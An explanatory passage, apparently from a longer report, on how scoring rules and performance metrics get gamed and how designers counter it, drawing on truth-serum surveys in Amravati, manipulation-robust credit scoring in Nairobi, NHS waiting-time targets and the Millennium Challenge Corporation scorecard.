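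The protection is also incomplete. Of every 76 people who say yes, 52 are dissatisfied, so an official who hears a yes can raise his estimate of the chance that the respondent is dissatisfied from 52 per cent to 68. With a spinner that forced a yes three times in four, his estimate would rise only to 59 per cent, but the margin of error for 1,000 people would grow to 8 percentage points.

The bigger worry is people who ignore the coin. A satisfied man who tosses heads may not want to call himself dissatisfied, as the rules require. If one person in ten says no regardless, the share saying yes drops from 76 to 68.4 per cent, and the researchers will estimate that 37 per cent are dissatisfied. In a direct survey, the same one in ten would have lowered the estimate only from 52 to 47 per cent. With the coin, the region's satisfaction score comes out at 63 instead of 48, more than enough to prevent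 the takeover.

Randomised response may help a frightened resident, but the doubling that removes the coin's effect also doubles the effect of every false answer, including lies from residents who want to block the takeover.

### Neighbours in Amravati

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested payments for honesty among people who had something to gain by lying. They worked with 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, India. The researchers put them into groups of about five neighbours, who typically visited each other 22 times a month. Each person ranked everyone in the group, including themselves, on measures such as household income, profits and assets. At the end of the session, one or two members of each group won a $100 grant in a lottery.

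The researchers told half the groups that their rankings were only for research, and the rest that whoever the group ranked highest would get extra lottery tickets. They also randomly chose which groups to pay for truthful answers and which groups would see each other's rankings.

To measure accuracy, they compared the rankings with what owners had said about their own finances in an earlier survey, before anyone knew about the exercise. A score of 0.136, for example, means that an owner whom the neighbours placed 10 percentiles higher was, on average, only 1.4 percentiles higher in the survey. These are the scores for groups that answered in private:

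| Who the ranking was about | Payment for truthfulness | Research only | Grant at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | No | 0.136 | 0.112 |
| Neighbours | Yes | 0.284 | 0.255 |
| Themselves | No | 0.210 | 0.161 |
| Themselves | Yes | 0.191 | 0.075 |

The damage from the stakes is clearest when all the groups are pooled, with accuracy falling by 35 per cent for individual rankings and 24 per cent for the group's average ranking. Accuracy fell less among unpaid groups ranking their neighbours, from 0.136 to 0.112, and that fall could easily be due to chance.

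Payments more than doubled the accuracy of rankings of neighbours, whether or not a grant was at stake. The researchers used the robust Bayesian truth serum, which the computer scientists Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed for small groups. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2021), in *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, explain how it works for a yes-or-no judgement. Suppose Anil says that a tailor runs a good business. The researchers take a second neighbour's prediction of how many people will agree, and raise it a little. If Anil had said no, they would have lowered it. They then score the adjusted prediction against a third neighbour's answer, using the quadratic rule, and pay Anil according to the score. If Anil thinks the tailor is good, he has reason to expect that others have noticed too, so he should want the prediction raised.

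Hardly any respondents could have followed this, and the researchers did not explain it. They said only that honest people would earn more, about 100 rupees on average, or two-thirds of a day's wage. An earlier experiment suggests that this was enough. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) found that respondents maximised their expected payment by answering truthfully. The truth serum also made people about as accurate as a simple payment for being right did, even though surveyors had explained the simple payment in full.

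In the VoxDev article *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), the researchers wrote that payments had "virtually eliminated the temptation to lie". That is probably too strong. Payments improved accuracy just as much when no grant was at stake and people had little reason to lie, so some of the gain may have come from respondents taking more care. Paid groups, unlike unpaid ones, also had to lay out 20 coins for each neighbour to show how they expected others to rank that person, and this step may have made them think harder. But unpaid respondents who answered in private ranked relatives and close friends above other neighbours, and payments reduced this favouritism. Payments probably both reduced lying and made respondents more careful, but the experiment cannot show how much each effect contributed.

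Payments had no detectable effect on the rankings people gave themselves. With a grant at stake, the estimate even fell from 0.161 to 0.075, though that could be chance. This suggests that payments may not help the region's satisfaction survey, which asks people only about themselves. Asking residents about their neighbours would be closer to what worked in Amravati, but satisfaction is harder for neighbours to observe than a shop or a motorbike.

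The researchers tried two cheaper methods. Letting the group see everyone's rankings more than doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, but made little difference when a grant was at stake. An audience may discourage lying, but it may also include relatives who expect a favour. The other method was to have people rank their neighbours in strict order, so that moving one person up meant moving another down. The prospect of a grant reduced the accuracy of individual rankings by 30 per cent under this method, compared with 42 per cent when respondents could place everybody in the top fifth of the community. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance.

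Honest rankings would be valuable to a lender. In the published version, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) estimate that an average owner earned a return of 9.4 per cent a month on the grant, while those whom neighbours placed in the top third earned between 24 and 30 per cent. But no grant was at stake when neighbours ranked who would gain most from one, so the loss of accuracy was found in answers to the questions about income, profits and assets. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, repeated the analysis and found one minor coding error, which did not change the main conclusions. After the correction, facts such as an owner's education and working hours predicted returns better than the neighbours did, though using both was generally better still.

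### What the payment has to outweigh

The stakes in Amravati were small. A top ranking brought one extra ticket, though respondents did not know the number. In a group of five with a single grant, the extra ticket raised the top-ranked person's chance of winning from 20 per cent to 20.8 per cent, which was worth about 48 rupees. The payments for truthfulness averaged 25 rupees a question. A respondent who guessed that the extra tickets were worth more would have had a stronger reason to lie, but both sums were still modest.

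A payment can also be small when a single respondent has little to gain. The dissatisfied teacher described earlier stood to gain 8 units of goodwill by calling herself satisfied and valued telling the truth at 6, so any payment above 2 units for honesty would change her answer. In the truth-serum example, an honest answer scored about 0.29 points more than a lie, so the central government would have to pay her about 7 units per point.

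The regional government has far more at stake. If it values staying in power at 100,000 units and compiles the satisfaction figure itself, a bonus for reporting an honest 48 would have to be worth more than 100,000 units to it. Paying the respondents instead does not solve this, because the regional government can pay them too. Suppose the central government offers each of 1,000 respondents 10 units for honesty, for a total of 10,000. Under the original rule, which averages health, income and satisfaction, six more points of satisfaction raise the region's index from 58 to 60. The regional government therefore needs only 60 of the 1,000 to lie, and could offer them 20 units each, for a total of 1,200. It would need to know who was in the sample, which it would if it ran the survey.

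## Scoring rules that allow for gaming

The central government cannot count on outbidding everyone who would pay for a false answer. It can instead assume that people will game the score and correct for that in advance. Lenders who judge applicants by their phone use need a similar correction. One African lender lost $30,000 in a day to a fraudster who had spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out its formula. Companies usually respond to gaming by keeping the formula secret and refitting it when it stops working. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) instead fit the formula to the behaviour that it will cause.

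### Fitting a rule to the response it causes

In their model, each person has a natural level of some behaviour, such as making 20 calls a week, and the cost of departing from it rises with the square of the change. Suppose a rule pays *β* for each extra call, and making *s* extra calls costs (*c*/2)*s*². A person adds calls until the next one costs as much as it pays, which happens at *s* = *β*/*c*. If *β* is 2 cents and *c* is 0.5, she makes 4 extra calls, which earn her 8 cents and cost her 4 cents' worth of effort.

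An ordinary regression chooses an intercept *α* and a weight *β* to minimise the average of

(*y* − *α* − *βx*)²

where *y* is the right decision for a person and *x* is her natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues add the expected response and minimise the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*)]²

A larger *β* now draws more information from *x* but also causes more gaming, so the best weight is a compromise.

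Björkegren and colleagues compared an ordinary scoring rule with one that anticipates gaming, in a simulation with three behaviours where the most informative was also the easiest to change. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on natural behaviour and 4,198 once people responded to it. Refitting it to the new behaviour cut the error to 1,491, but the next refit raised it to 4,215, and the error was still swinging after 1,000 rounds. The rule that anticipated the response had an error of about 7 with or without gaming. The researchers chose these settings to make gaming very damaging, so the size of the gap means little. The swings are more worrying, because each new rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it.

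### When everyone games equally

If everyone finds gaming equally easy, its effect on scores is simple to undo. In the example above, everyone makes 4 extra calls, so the lender can subtract 8 cents from every score. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out this correction for formulas with many measures.

They find that the correction depends on what makes gaming difficult. If the difficulty depends on the absolute size of the change, as with the calls, the intercept should fall and the weights can stay the same. If it depends on the percentage change, as it might for a firm exaggerating its profits, those with higher true values exaggerate by more, so the weights have to fall. For example, if everyone inflates a figure by a tenth, a weight of 1.1 should become 1.

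Hennessy and Goodhart also show that a common statistical technique happens to give some protection against gaming. Statisticians often penalise large weights to stop a formula from fitting quirks in the data. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared weights, and lasso limits the sum of their absolute sizes. If gaming has the quadratic cost described above, with the same *c* for every measure, it inflates each prediction by the sum that ridge regression limits, divided by *c*. With weights of 3 and 4 and a *c* of 5, predictions are too high by (9 + 16)/5 = 5 points. Halving both weights cuts the inflation to 1.25 points. The sum that lasso limits is similarly linked to the inflation only when the cost of gaming is extremely steep.

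The protection is crude because a standard penalty doesn't depend on how easy each measure is to fake. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, lasso first dropped the behaviour that was harder to manipulate, because it was slightly less informative.

Correcting the score does not stop the gaming, either. In the example with weights of 3 and 4, everyone spends effort worth 2.5 points on gaming and gains no advantage, because the formula subtracts 5 points from everyone's score. Anyone who refuses to game gets a score 5 points too low. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will ignore the wasted effort and so set larger weights than is best for society.

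### When some people are better at gaming

The correction fails when people differ in their ability to game, because a high scorer may then either deserve the score or be good at gaming. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik called this muddled information in 2019. They later showed that a decision-maker should commit in advance to a rule that will look inefficient afterwards, a result that Hennessy and Goodhart summarise.

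To see why, suppose a country has many regions whose true scores on some measure have a standard deviation of 10 points. The central government gives the measure a weight *w*, and regions game it in proportion to *w*. At a weight of 1, gaming adds an amount that also has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to the true score. Once the government has subtracted the average amount of gaming, its average squared error is

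100(1 − *w*)² + 100*w*⁴

The first term is the information lost by giving the measure too little weight. The second is the effect of gaming, which grows quickly with the weight because a larger weight encourages more gaming and makes each gamed point count for more.

At a weight of 1, the typical error (the square root of this average) is 10 points, no better than ignoring the measure. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 5.4 points. But a weight of 0.74 would fit the data produced under that weight better, with an error of 5.1. If the government switches to 0.74, regions will expect a higher weight and game more. Repeated refitting eventually settles at a weight of 0.68 and an error of 5.6, so the government does better by keeping the weight at 0.59.

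Most of the benefit in this example comes from cutting the weight well below 1, and the commitment adds only 0.2 points. A government that refits its formula every few years would still get most of the benefit if the refitting converges. It did not converge in the simulation with three behaviours.

Giving manipulable behaviour less weight can be a mistake, because the ability to game can itself be informative. A phone's battery level is easy to change, for instance, but someone organised enough to keep her phone charged to get a loan may also be organised enough to repay it. If the people who game most easily are the ones a lender wants, Björkegren and colleagues' method tends to give manipulable behaviour more weight.

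### Paying people to act rich in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones, such as when they called or texted and which other apps they opened. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app recorded.

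To measure the cost of changing each behaviour, they offered people randomly chosen rewards for one behaviour a week. Someone might earn 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. Other people received a flat payment that week whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In this table, the last column is 1/*c*, the response that the model predicts to a reward of 1 cent for each action:

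| Behaviour | Estimated cost (*c*) | Extra actions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people texting the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and calls made were easier to change than calls received, which require someone else's help. Complicated measures, such as the day-to-day variation in a person's texting, were harder to change than simple counts. In the online appendix to the published version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list costs in the billions for a few measures, probably only because hardly anyone responded. The estimates for texts are also rough. A simpler calculation gave a response of 25 extra texts sent, with a standard error of 16.

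People differed in their ability to game, as Frankel and Kartik's argument requires. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

In the last weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified a participant as, say, a high earner. The researchers randomly chose whether the app used a standard lasso rule or one that allowed for gaming, and whether participants saw the formula. The standard rule for income rewarded calls made and texts received, and deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The rule that allowed for gaming kept nearly all the reward for calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.1 cents and gave no reward for texts received.

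Across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess, the typical error in payments was:

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that allows for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, disclosing it therefore increased error by 23 per cent, while disclosing the rule that allowed for gaming increased error by only 9.3 per cent. The rule that allowed for gaming performed about 11 per cent worse when disclosed than when kept secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier draft of the paper, put the 9.3 per cent figure at about 8 per cent. The paper has since appeared in the *American Economic Review*'s ninth issue of 2026, according to EconPapers.

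The experiment is better evidence about secrecy than the leaked formula in Colombia, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the rule. Among people who saw it, three-quarters of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded. Among people who knew only what kind of person it rewarded, such as high earners, most of the changes were in the wrong direction. But each challenge lasted less than a week, and the researchers never gave a secret challenge to anyone who had already seen a formula for the same characteristic. A real lender's customers have months to experiment and share what they learn, so secrecy would probably protect its formula less.

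The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose characteristics partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this favours cases where gaming matters. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance. Phone use was also a poor guide to income to begin with, explaining only about 3 per cent of the variation.

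Few governments will run months of experiments before publishing an index. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, using the guesses still improved the income rule about four-fifths as much as using the measured costs did, but it made almost no difference to a rule for guessing intelligence. Rough knowledge of which measures are easy to fake may therefore be worth using, though two simulated rules are weak evidence.

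### New weights for the region

The central government could apply the same idea to its takeover rule by giving less weight to satisfaction, the easiest component to fake. Suppose health and income now count for 0.45 each and satisfaction for 0.10. Using the earlier costs of 5, 3 and 1 units a point, the cheapest way to gain two points changes:

| Component | Points needed | Cost with new weights | Cost with equal weights |
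|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 4.4 | 22 | 30 |
| Income | 4.4 | 13 | 18 |
| Satisfaction | 20 | 20 | 6 |

The regional government now has to spend about 13 units instead of 6, and it would inflate incomes instead of satisfaction. Faking health has also become cheaper because health counts for more.

The new weights also raise the region's score to 27 + 29.7 + 4.8 = 61.5, enough to avoid the takeover. The central government would have to raise the threshold to 63.5 to leave the region two points short, as before. That would hurt a region with 50 for health, 52 for income and 78 for satisfaction, whose score has already dropped from exactly 60 to 53.7 under the new weights. Its residents could reasonably object that their satisfaction now counts for less because people elsewhere might lie about theirs.

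If the only aim were to make gaming hard, the weights should be proportional to the effort needed to fake each component, at 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Raising the score by two points would then take 18 units by any route, and no other weights could make the easiest route harder. But these weights would give health five times the weight of satisfaction even if residents cared about both equally, and a regional government that never cheated would have little reason to do anything about loneliness. Hennessy and Goodhart mention a more balanced approach by the economist Ian Ball, which underweights some measures to deter gaming and overweights others to keep the score right on average.

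### Hiding, drawing or postponing the measure

Designers can change more than the weights. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) also suggests keeping the measure secret, randomising it, using several measures, or choosing the measure after people have acted. He recommends imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it, which is an inexpensive way to get rough estimates of the costs that the Kenyan survey asked about.

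Keeping the formula secret makes the score harder to game, but Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and the perception of fairness. It also protects the officials who run the formula, since outsiders cannot check whether they applied it consistently.

Designers can publish the scoring formula but hide which component will count, choosing it at random. If the reward rises linearly with the score, people gain as much on average from faking satisfaction when it has a one-in-three chance of being the only component as when it has a fixed weight of one-third. Björkegren and colleagues note that uncertainty about the weights deters people only if they dislike risk.

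Suppose the central government judged the region on one component drawn at random, with a pass mark of 60. The region would pass on health or income and fail on satisfaction, so its government could remove a one-in-three risk of takeover by faking 12 points of satisfaction. That is twice as many as it needs under the average, but still little effort for a government trying to stay in power. The draw would also be unfair, because two regions with identical scores could be treated differently if one drew health and the other satisfaction. Residents would be right to object to choosing their government by lottery. Randomisation is easier to defend for choosing which AI test scenarios to run, as long as the sample is large enough that luck has little effect on the result.

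Using several measures reduces the weight on each one. If satisfaction's third of the index were split equally between the survey and two new measures that were hard to fake, the survey would count for one-ninth. Raising the index by two points would then take 18 more points on the survey and cost 18 units, as much as faking income. Hennessy and Goodhart find a similar benefit from averaging different formulas. If one formula puts a weight of 4 on calls and another puts 4 on texts, the average puts 2 on each. When calls and texts are equally easy to change, this halves the effort that people waste on gaming.

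More measures make a score harder to understand, though, and Manheim warns that a complicated metric may motivate people less. Adding measures can also make cheating by officials harder to spot. The 2020 draft by Björkegren and colleagues cites research by the economist Paul Niehaus and others, who found that adding poverty indicators can worsen the targeting of aid when corrupt officials apply them, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

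If the measure is chosen afterwards, people have nothing specific to aim at. OpenAI came close to doing this when it wrote two alignment tests after training GPT-6 Astra. But whoever chooses the measure may already know, or be able to guess, which one will give the result they want, as Djankov did with Azerbaijan's score at the World Bank. A government could reduce this risk by depositing a sealed list of possible measures with a court and letting someone else draw from it. But it would still punish regions for missing a target they had never seen, and they would learn too late what they should have improved.

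### When cheating pays

An official tempted to enter a false figure can compare what it would gain with the chance of being caught and the penalty. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, cheating pays on average when

*G* > *p* × *F*

With a gain (*G*) of 10 and a penalty (*F*) of 40, the probability of detection (*p*) has to be above 25 per cent to deter an official who cares only about the average result. If the official also loses the gain when caught, gaming is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *F*, so a probability above 20 per cent is enough to deter it.

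The takeover rule makes deterrence harder. A regional government that honestly reports a score of 58 loses power. If the only penalty for cheating is also a takeover, it has nothing to lose by reporting 60, however good the auditors are. The central government needs a further penalty, such as fines or prison for the officials responsible. If staying in power is worth 100,000 units to them and auditors catch one cheat in four, the further penalty must exceed 300,000 units. If auditors catch six in ten, about 67,000 is enough. The party notices in China that named places but mostly omitted the punishments may therefore have deterred few people.

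Auditors can check a satisfaction survey by interviewing some respondents again. Suppose survey staff changed 60 of 1,000 answers from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied". Five new interviews would have a 27 per cent chance of including at least one changed answer. That chance looks high enough to deter someone facing the odds in the first example, but honest answers change too. If one person in ten answers differently on another day, five interviews in a region where staff changed nothing would have a 41 per cent chance of turning up at least one mismatch.

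The auditors therefore need a larger sample and a stricter test. If they interview 200 people again and act only when more than 14 per cent of the answers differ, they will wrongly accuse about 3 per cent of honest regions and catch nearly 60 per cent of those that changed 60 answers. If they can audit only some regions, they must audit more than four in ten to keep the overall chance of detection above 25 per cent.

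These interviews would catch staff who changed answers but not residents who lied, because a resident who said she was satisfied in order to prevent a takeover will probably give the same answer again.

Where auditing works, it makes a component more expensive to fake, so the component can keep its weight. If the risk of punishment raised the cost of faking a point of satisfaction from 1 unit to 3, the region's government would have to spend 18 units to raise its score by two points under the original equal weights, compared with 13 units under weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Residents' satisfaction would also still count for a third of the score.

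## Setting the trigger and deciding who can overrule it

Better weights and audits make a score more accurate, but someone still has to decide what a score of 58 should trigger. The takeover rule uses a single cut-off, which is quick and predictable and leaves officials little room to favour anyone. However, it also means that two points can decide whether a regional government keeps power. The central government could instead scale the penalty to the score, wait longer before acting, set more conditions for a takeover, or use the score only to decide which regions to inspect.

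### Alternatives to a single cut-off

Under a graduated rule, the penalty grows with the shortfall. Suppose a region keeps all its powers at a score of 70, loses a twentieth of them for each point below that, and has none left at 50. If full power is worth 100,000 units to the regional government, two extra points are now worth 10,000. If auditors catch one cheat in four, the extra penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 300,000 units to 30,000, which a court might actually impose. But every region between 50 and 70 now has a reason to game its score, whereas before it was mainly those just below 60. Graduated rules also suit money better than power, because it is easier to pay part of a grant than to run part of a region.

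Another option is to act only after several bad years in a row, which protects regions from bad luck. Suppose a region's true score is 62 and each year's measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The region has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 60 in any given year, but less than a 2 per cent chance of doing so three years running. However, the rule also delays action against regions whose true score is below 60. A region whose true score is 56 keeps its government for at least three years, and has a one-in-four chance of keeping it longer because it scored 60 or more at least once in that time.

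A trigger that requires three bad years in a row is also easy to avoid. The regional government can pay its survey-month bonus every third year and never be taken over. Averaging the three years is harder to game, because a region at 58 then needs six extra index points over the period instead of two. Requiring consecutive years works better as a condition for the result that the gamer wants. If a region under central control had to score 60 three years in a row to get its powers back, it would have to fake all three scores, and money borrowed in the first year would fall due in the second.

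Requiring several conditions at once stops a region from making up for a bad component with one that is easier to fake. But each condition is another chance for an honest region to fail. If a good region has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only about a 73 per cent chance of passing all three. Letting regions choose which condition to meet makes it easier for honest regions to pass, but also easier to cheat. If faking one condition takes 30 units of effort and faking another takes 10, a cheat needs 40 units when both are required and only 10 when either is enough.

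The mildest trigger only starts a review. Inspectors visit any region that scores below 60, look at the original records and talk to residents, and can discover that a low score was bad luck. This takes months and gives the inspectors discretion, so regions will lobby them. Inspectors also miss any region that fakes a score of 60 or higher, though reviewing some high scorers at random would catch some of these.

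### Wrong passes and wrong alarms

Suppose the central government scores 100 regions. Fifty pass and deserve to, ten pass by cheating, and 40 report honestly and fail. Of the 60 regions that pass, 83 per cent deserve to. If checks catch six of the ten cheats, 54 regions pass and 93 per cent of them deserve to.

Those percentages leave out the honest regions that the checks wrongly accuse. The repeat interviews described earlier, with a limit of 14 per cent on mismatched answers, caught nearly six cheats in ten but also accused about 3 per cent of honest regions. Lowering the limit to 12 per cent would catch about 85 per cent of cheats and accuse about 15 per cent of honest regions. This table counts each wrong alarm as a cost of 1:

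| Check | Cheats that pass | Good regions failed | Cost if a wrong pass costs 1 | Cost if a wrong pass costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 14 per cent limit | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 41.5 |
| 12 per cent limit | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 22.5 |

With the 12 per cent limit, 97 per cent of passes are genuine, the best result on this measure. Compared with the 14 per cent limit, it stops 2.5 more cheats but also fails six more good regions. The 12 per cent limit is worthwhile only if a wrong pass does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong alarm.

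For a takeover, the wrong alarm may well be worse, because residents lose a government that was serving them properly. For a company releasing an AI model, a missed alarm may be worse, since a delay like the one OpenAI accepted with GPT-6.1 Astra is expensive but reversible. The harm from a mistake also depends on what an alarm leads to. If exceeding the 12 per cent limit only brings in more inspectors, a wrong alarm wastes some of their time, and the strict limit becomes the better choice.

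### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's National Health Service tried hard cut-offs with heavy penalties. Between 2001 and 2005 the government gave hospitals a rating of zero to three stars, based largely on waiting-time targets, and managers of hospitals with no stars risked losing their jobs. One target required emergency departments to treat, admit or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent longer than that fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

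Waiting times might have fallen anyway, so *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not put its managers under the same pressure. Waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected care that was monitored less closely, or that patients left hospital in worse health. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi compared England with Wales and also found that the English regime had reduced long waits.

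Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because waiting time was measured only from when patients entered the hospital. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring performance. In the worst case, an eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

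*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for this kind of harm from the emergency target by testing whether hospitals had neglected other work or only appeared to be faster. It found no evidence of any of the harms that critics had predicted. This does not contradict the Bristol case, which involved a different target, and a study of hospitals across the country might not detect a few dozen badly treated patients.

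*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), a later study of individual patients, estimated that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by about 14 per cent. It also found that the target distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to admit more people than they otherwise would have. Despite the gaming, the target probably did more good than harm. This is probably because emergency patients benefit directly from being seen sooner, so most ways of meeting the target helped them. A higher satisfaction score does much less for a resident who is still dissatisfied.

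### The Millennium Challenge scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency founded in 2004, combines several kinds of trigger. It offers poorer countries large grants called compacts, which averaged about $350 million over five years in its first decade. MCC looks at what a government has already done, whereas donors had often paid for promises. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2010), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, recall that Kenya agreed to the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and backtracked each time after receiving the money.

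The current rules are in MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). A scorecard rates each country on 22 indicators, from inflation to child health, and to pass it a country must:

- pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators;
- pass the indicator for personal freedom, by scoring more than 25 out of 60;
- pass either the indicator for control of corruption or the one for government accountability.

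For most indicators, a country passes by beating the median of countries with similar incomes. Its government therefore cannot know the pass mark in advance, which makes it harder to aim just above the line, but the country can also fail because others improved. Counting passes also encourages a country with ten passes to work on the indicator where it is closest to the median rather than one where it is far behind. The compulsory indicators limit this, because a country cannot make up for failing them by passing easier ones.

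The agency avoids using its own data or data that come directly from candidate countries. Rose and Wiebe, in *MCC at 10*, add that it counts missing data as a failure, so a government gains nothing by withholding an embarrassing figure. Outside data are safer but can still be manipulated. MCC's measure of how easy it is to start a business used to come from *Doing Business*, whose staff altered data under pressure. Another indicator, for the poorest countries, divides the number of girls in the last year of primary school, excluding those repeating it, by the number of girls of the usual age for that year. A ministry could raise this figure by recording repeaters as new pupils, even if an international body publishes the result.

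Passing the scorecard only qualifies a country for consideration. The agency's board then weighs other evidence, the funds available and the opportunities for investment. It can offer a smaller "threshold programme" to a country that narrowly misses qualifying, so the rule is partly graduated. The board must also reselect a country each year while its compact is being planned, so one good year is not enough. In its first ten years, MCC suspended, ended, held back or declined to renew support for 13 of the 35 countries it had chosen for compacts.

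### Reform or gaming

Governments take the MCC scorecard seriously. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reports that the country passed 12 indicators, one more than it needed. "If we had failed this scorecard, it was case closed," the finance minister said, according to The Liberian Post.

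The first attempt to measure the effect, Zajonc and Johnson's *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2006), found that potential recipients improved 25 per cent more indicators after MCC was created than before, allowing for general trends. Economic growth did not rise to match, possibly because governments had worked on the indicators alone, but two years is too short for most reforms to affect growth. According to USAID's inspector general (USAID OIG, 2018), the researchers did not consider the results conclusive.

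Öhler and colleagues compared corruption in countries that stood to gain from MCC with corruption in other countries, before and after the announcement. Control of corruption improved strongly at first, but the effect then seemed to weaken as governments grew less sure when the money would come and how much they would get.

Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform* describes a larger study, which covered 118 countries from 2004 to 2010 and used 14,000 observations assembled over ten years. The study found that 45 of the countries had made reforms in response to the criteria. The effect was stronger where a president or prime minister had shown interest in qualifying and had given technocrats the power to make changes. Countries that usually voted with the United States at the United Nations were less likely to reform, perhaps because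 they expected American money anyway.

Surveys of officials and other stakeholders are less consistent. MCC cites one in which 92 per cent of respondents believed the criteria had affected reform in their country. *Does the “MCC Effect” Exist?* (Parks and Rice, 2013) found more influence on corruption and fiscal policy than on democracy. A later survey by the same researchers found the scorecards less influential. An analyst at the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, found the difference hard to explain.

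Together these studies make a fair case that some governments changed policies to qualify, but they provide much weaker evidence on how much of the improvement was gaming. A government can pass a law that raises its score and never enforce it, and a count of improved indicators would include that as a reform. The lack of a scandal like Colombia's is mildly reassuring, but nobody seems to have checked the scorecard data as thoroughly as Camacho and Conover checked the poverty records.

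### When the board departs from the score

Decision-makers with discretion can correct for a score that is out of date or imprecise. In MCC's first ten years, 93 per cent of the countries its board chose for compacts had met the criteria when first selected. The exceptions were Mozambique once and Georgia twice. By 2004, both countries had made substantial reforms after the data were collected, and both soon met the criteria, as the board had expected.

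It can also let in other interests. The Secretary of State chaired the board, and officials held five of its nine seats. In 2006 the board chose Jordan, an American ally that met the formal criteria but failed all three indicators of democracy. No other country with that record had been chosen for a first compact. Rose and Wiebe think the choice can reasonably be defended, since Jordan had just agreed to a programme to strengthen its democratic institutions. They are more critical of the selection of Tunisia for a threshold programme in 2011. Such programmes are meant to help countries qualify for a compact, but the agency already knew that Tunisia would be too rich to qualify the following year.

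Refusing to use discretion can also be a mistake. In December 2013 the board did not reselect Benin and Sierra Leone, which were already planning compacts, because their corruption scores were below the median. MCC suggested that all four outside members would have voted against them. Those members were there to resist political pressure, but the corruption indicator was too imprecise to justify much confidence in a narrow failure. The Center for Global Development also says the data imperfectly reflect the countries' ranks and changes over time. Benin signed a compact in 2015.

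Discretion also weakens the incentive to reform. A government that expects the board to choose its own friends has less reason to improve its score, whether honestly or by gaming it. Öhler and colleagues' results on uncertainty suggest this, as do the voting patterns at the United Nations.

The board doesn't need to overrule a score if the agency can change the rules. Under the old rules, a country that scored at or below the median for control of corruption failed. The 2026 rules let it pass on government accountability instead. Saldinger (2025), in *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria*, reported that the changes loosened key criteria, notably on corruption. The changes also made one requirement stricter, since countries must now pass on personal freedom, whereas they could previously pass on either political rights or civil liberties. The Center for Global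 Development lists Ecuador and Bolivia among the countries that avoided rejection because the agency dropped the old corruption rule.

A month after the new scorecards came out, the board chose Ecuador for a compact and Bolivia and Guatemala for threshold programmes. MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) credits Ecuador with "strong performance on the MCC scorecard" and calls it a key partner in the region. There is no evidence that the agency changed the rule to help Ecuador. Still, choosing Ecuador under the old rule would have been a visible exception, like Georgia, and the change meant the board had no exception to explain.

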